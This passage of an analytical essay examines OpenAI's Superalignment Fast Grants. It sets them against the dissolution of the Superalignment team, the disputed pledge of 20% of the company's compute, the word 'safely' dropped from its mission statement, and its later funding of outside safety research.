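Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had their best opportunity to mention the grants on 18 May 2024, when they replied to public criticism from Leike, who had just resigned. In the reply, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces in full, they cited the work of making GPT-4 safe to release, OpenAI's early calls for international governance and its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing models for catastrophic risks. They also described scalable oversight,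 one of the three research directions named in the grants announcement, as a hard problem that still needed solving. They did not say that OpenAI was funding outsiders to work on it.

Three days later, OpenAI (2024) listed ten safety practices for an international AI summit in Seoul. The list includes the Cybersecurity Grant Program, which pays outside security researchers, but not the Superalignment Fast Grants. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the next summit in Paris, mentions the cybersecurity grants again, along with "the $10M AI Safety Fund", a separate industry programme run through the Frontier Model Forum.

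The nonprofit's 2024 tax return comes closer, because OpenAI wrote in its summary of the year that it had supported alignment and safety research. The summary does not name the programme, and the word "Superalignment" appears only in the itemised list of grants.

Journalists did mention the programme by name when it began. Tom's Guide described its aims accurately in *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, but the headline was premature because OpenAI had only just opened applications.

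OpenAI did not mention the grants when a departing executive accused it of neglecting safety. This is mildly reassuring, because a company that had made them mainly for publicity would probably have brought them up. But mentioning them that week would almost certainly have reminded readers of the team OpenAI had just disbanded.

### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. He did not present this as a protest. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "that is both safe and beneficial". (AGI usually means a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of intellectual work.)

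Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and gave his reasons two days later. In the posts quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024), he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had announced a new model, GPT-4o, earlier that week.

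On the same Friday, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team and was moving the roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company described this as integrating their work more closely with the rest of its research, and said the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation started before either leader announced his departure, and OpenAI may have been choosing or paying grantees while it was under way.

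Altman first responded that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". In a longer reply on Saturday, he and Brockman said that OpenAI would accept later releases if it needed more time to meet its safety standards. They did not address Leike's complaint about computing power or explain why the team no longer existed. They focused mainly on testing and on learning from systems in use, although they also promised research "targeting different timescales". The Fast Grants fit the longer timescales because they concerned models that did not yet exist.

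### The compute pledge

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune on 21 May, the day OpenAI published its list of ten practices, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI gave the team far less in its quarterly budgets, and that senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. They named Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, as the executive who relayed the refusals, and said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

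All the sources were anonymous, and they told Kahn they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. Their account is still fairly credible, because Leike had written under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". They disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when the nonprofit's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

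On either account, the shortage overlapped with the launch of the grants in December 2023. OpenAI was offering graduate students $75,000 each for computing and research costs while, according to these sources, turning down similar requests from its own researchers. The sources also said that Sutskever did not help direct the team after Thanksgiving, three weeks before the launch, although OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the announcement.

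It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken the pledge by May 2024. In July 2023 it had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate this. The source offered several possible readings, and the table shows what each would mean as a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

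| Reading | First year | Second and third years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full share every year | 20% | 20% each | 20% |
| Equal parts | 5% | 5% each | 5% |
| Mostly at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% each | 14–17% |

If OpenAI meant the last of these, a very small allocation in the first year would have been on schedule. But the pledge would then have been nearly worthless to the team, which had four years to solve its problem and would have received most of its computing power in the fourth. This reading also does little to explain why OpenAI refused the team's requests, since a company planning to provide that much computing power later could have provided some of it earlier.

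That summer, Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four other US senators cited Kahn's report and asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. Their question overstated the promise, which covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of July that the company would continue to uphold the pledge, NDTV reported. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the computing power to go to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team".

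The original wording partly supports Kwon. In July 2023 OpenAI dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute. So the pledge was never strictly a budget for one team, although many people understood it that way. But Kwon described its purpose as "AI safety", which is much broader and could include work, such as preventing abuse of ChatGPT, that would not naturally count as superintelligence alignment. In his answer on the pledge, he gave no figure for how much computing power OpenAI had provided so far and did not mention the grants. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge on a literal reading.

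### What the payments can show

The grants were on a much tighter schedule: OpenAI was due to answer applicants by 17 March 2024, exactly two months before it confirmed the end of the team. If it kept to that schedule, it chose the recipients while Leike was still in charge. The nonprofit's return does not give the month in which it paid the grants, and the timing affects what the payments show. If it paid in April, OpenAI funded the programme while the people behind it were still there. Payments in June or later would be better evidence of reliability, because OpenAI would have honoured the awards after losing both leaders of the project.

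In either case, OpenAI did fund research, and it expected grantees to make their results public. Most of the traceable money went to universities, which had their own reasons to publish whatever they found. One grant is acknowledged in the Princeton paper on how shallow safety training can be, an unflattering subject for a company that sells trained models. A company interested only in good publicity could have funded research that was less likely to embarrass it.

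Critics can answer that the money may not have been OpenAI's, since a gift that probably came from Schmidt was enough to cover all the traceable grants. OpenAI's defenders might reply that somebody still had to design the programme, select the researchers and sign the agreements, and that persuading a wealthy donor to pay for alignment research helps the field. That is a good defence of the programme's value, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI was willing to spend its own money, which most people would want to know when judging its commitment.

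The programme's small size also weakens it as evidence of a commitment to safety. OpenAI never put a dollar value on its pledge of a fifth of its secured computing power. If that fifth were worth only $10 million, the total would be worth $50 million, which is implausibly low for a company whose main expense, as Lawfare noted, was computing power. The full $10 million is also only about 0.15% of the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised from investors in late 2024.

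The grants were weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities because they were cheap relative to its budget. A company deeply worried about superintelligence would probably have made them, but so might one that was only moderately interested in safety or wanted good relations with universities. If OpenAI had given the Superalignment team a large share of its scarce computing power, that would have been much stronger evidence of deep concern, because the power had other profitable uses. The programme may still have been well worth having, since a $200,000 grant buys the same amount of research whatever share of OpenAI's budget it represents.

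Finally, the grantees had no say in how OpenAI trained, tested or released its models, and the company was free to ignore their findings. Research grants rarely give anyone such powers, so it would be unfair to fault the programme for this, and published results can help other developers even if OpenAI does not use them. The grants are reasonable evidence that OpenAI supported safety research, but because they placed no limits on the company itself, they are poor evidence that it would accept delays or other setbacks to its own products for the sake of safety.

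OpenAI has better evidence on that second point. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI wrote that a board committee on safety and security, formed in May 2024, could delay a major release until satisfied that safety concerns had been resolved. It also reported that government institutes in the United States and Britain had evaluated its o1 models. These arrangements at least concern OpenAI's own products, although OpenAI does not say in the update whether the committee has ever delayed a release.

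The grants are probably better evidence of the Superalignment team's priorities than of the priorities of OpenAI's leaders, though the leaders presumably approved the $10 million. The people who most wanted the programme were not necessarily the ones who decided how to divide the company's computing power, and Leike and Sutskever had both left within about five months of the launch.

### The missing word in the mission statement

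Critics have drawn a separate argument from the tax return that lists the Superalignment grants. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission statement there. In the previous year's return, the mission was to build AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, it is only to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

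Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the filings year by year and found that OpenAI added the word "safely" only in the 2022 return, so it appeared in two of nine returns. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word had been in every earlier filing, but the article's own list of past statements shows that this is wrong. The larger change is that the new statement doesn't mention safety at all, while every earlier version referred to "safe AI technology".

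Gioino reported OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Further down the 2024 return, OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it lists safety research among the year's achievements. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) summarised a New Yorker report as saying that OpenAI had dropped safety from its "most significant activities" on the form. This is probably the same edit, because the form has a single line for the "mission or most significant activities".

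The change has some practical importance. Willison pointed out that the tax authorities can use the mission statement to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose, and Ebrahim argues that without an explicit reference to safety, it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for it. But the change is not evidence that the nonprofit had stopped paying for safety research in 2024, because the same tax return lists the grants. The grants don't answer Ebrahim's complaint either. OpenAI paid them in 2024 but signed the return in November 2025, after a restructuring that left the nonprofit with a 26% stake in the business, so the grants can't show what its priorities were by then.

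### Later funding for outside researchers

OpenAI continued to support outside alignment research through other programmes. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced that OpenAI would give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The gift, which Business Today (2026) reported on 20 February 2026, was worth about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of a fund of more than £27 million. The other backers listed by UK AISI include Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations.

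This commitment is easier to check than the Fast Grants because OpenAI named one recipient and one amount. It also said its money would not influence which projects the institute chose. The sum is larger than all the money that can be traced from the 2023 programme. OpenAI argued that company laboratories have no particular advantage in some kinds of research, and that outsiders should prepare in case today's main methods stop working as models improve. It had given much the same reason for the Fast Grants, which it did not mention in the 2026 announcement.

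In the same month, OpenAI disbanded another internal group and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web loosely calls this team Superalignment's successor. Platformer describes its job as promoting OpenAI's mission, whereas Superalignment was a technical research project with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI had also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. OpenAI's support for outside researchers has therefore been steadier than its support for internal teams with "alignment" or "readiness" in their names, though some of the same work may have continued in other groups.

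The OpenAI Safety Fellowship drew more suspicion because of its timing. OpenAI announced it on social media shortly after noon on 6 April 2026, hours after the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into Altman's trustworthiness and the company's treatment of safety. According to The Next Web, Farrow himself pointed out the timing. OpenAI had almost certainly planned the fellowship before that morning, since the program already had a start date, an application form and workspace in Berkeley. But the company knew the article was coming, because the reporters had asked to interview its safety researchers, and it may have timed the announcement accordingly.

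The fellowship's terms are a better guide to its value than its date. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and they must produce a substantial piece of research. OpenAI's announcement says they do not get access to its internal systems, so they can study the models that customers use but cannot inspect how the company trains or supervises its unreleased ones. Like the Fast Grants, the fellowship may produce good research without giving outsiders any control over OpenAI's decisions.

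The Fast Grants seem to have had only one round. In September 2025 the programme's page still gave 18 February 2024 as the application deadline, though OpenAI could have made later awards by invitation without updating the page.
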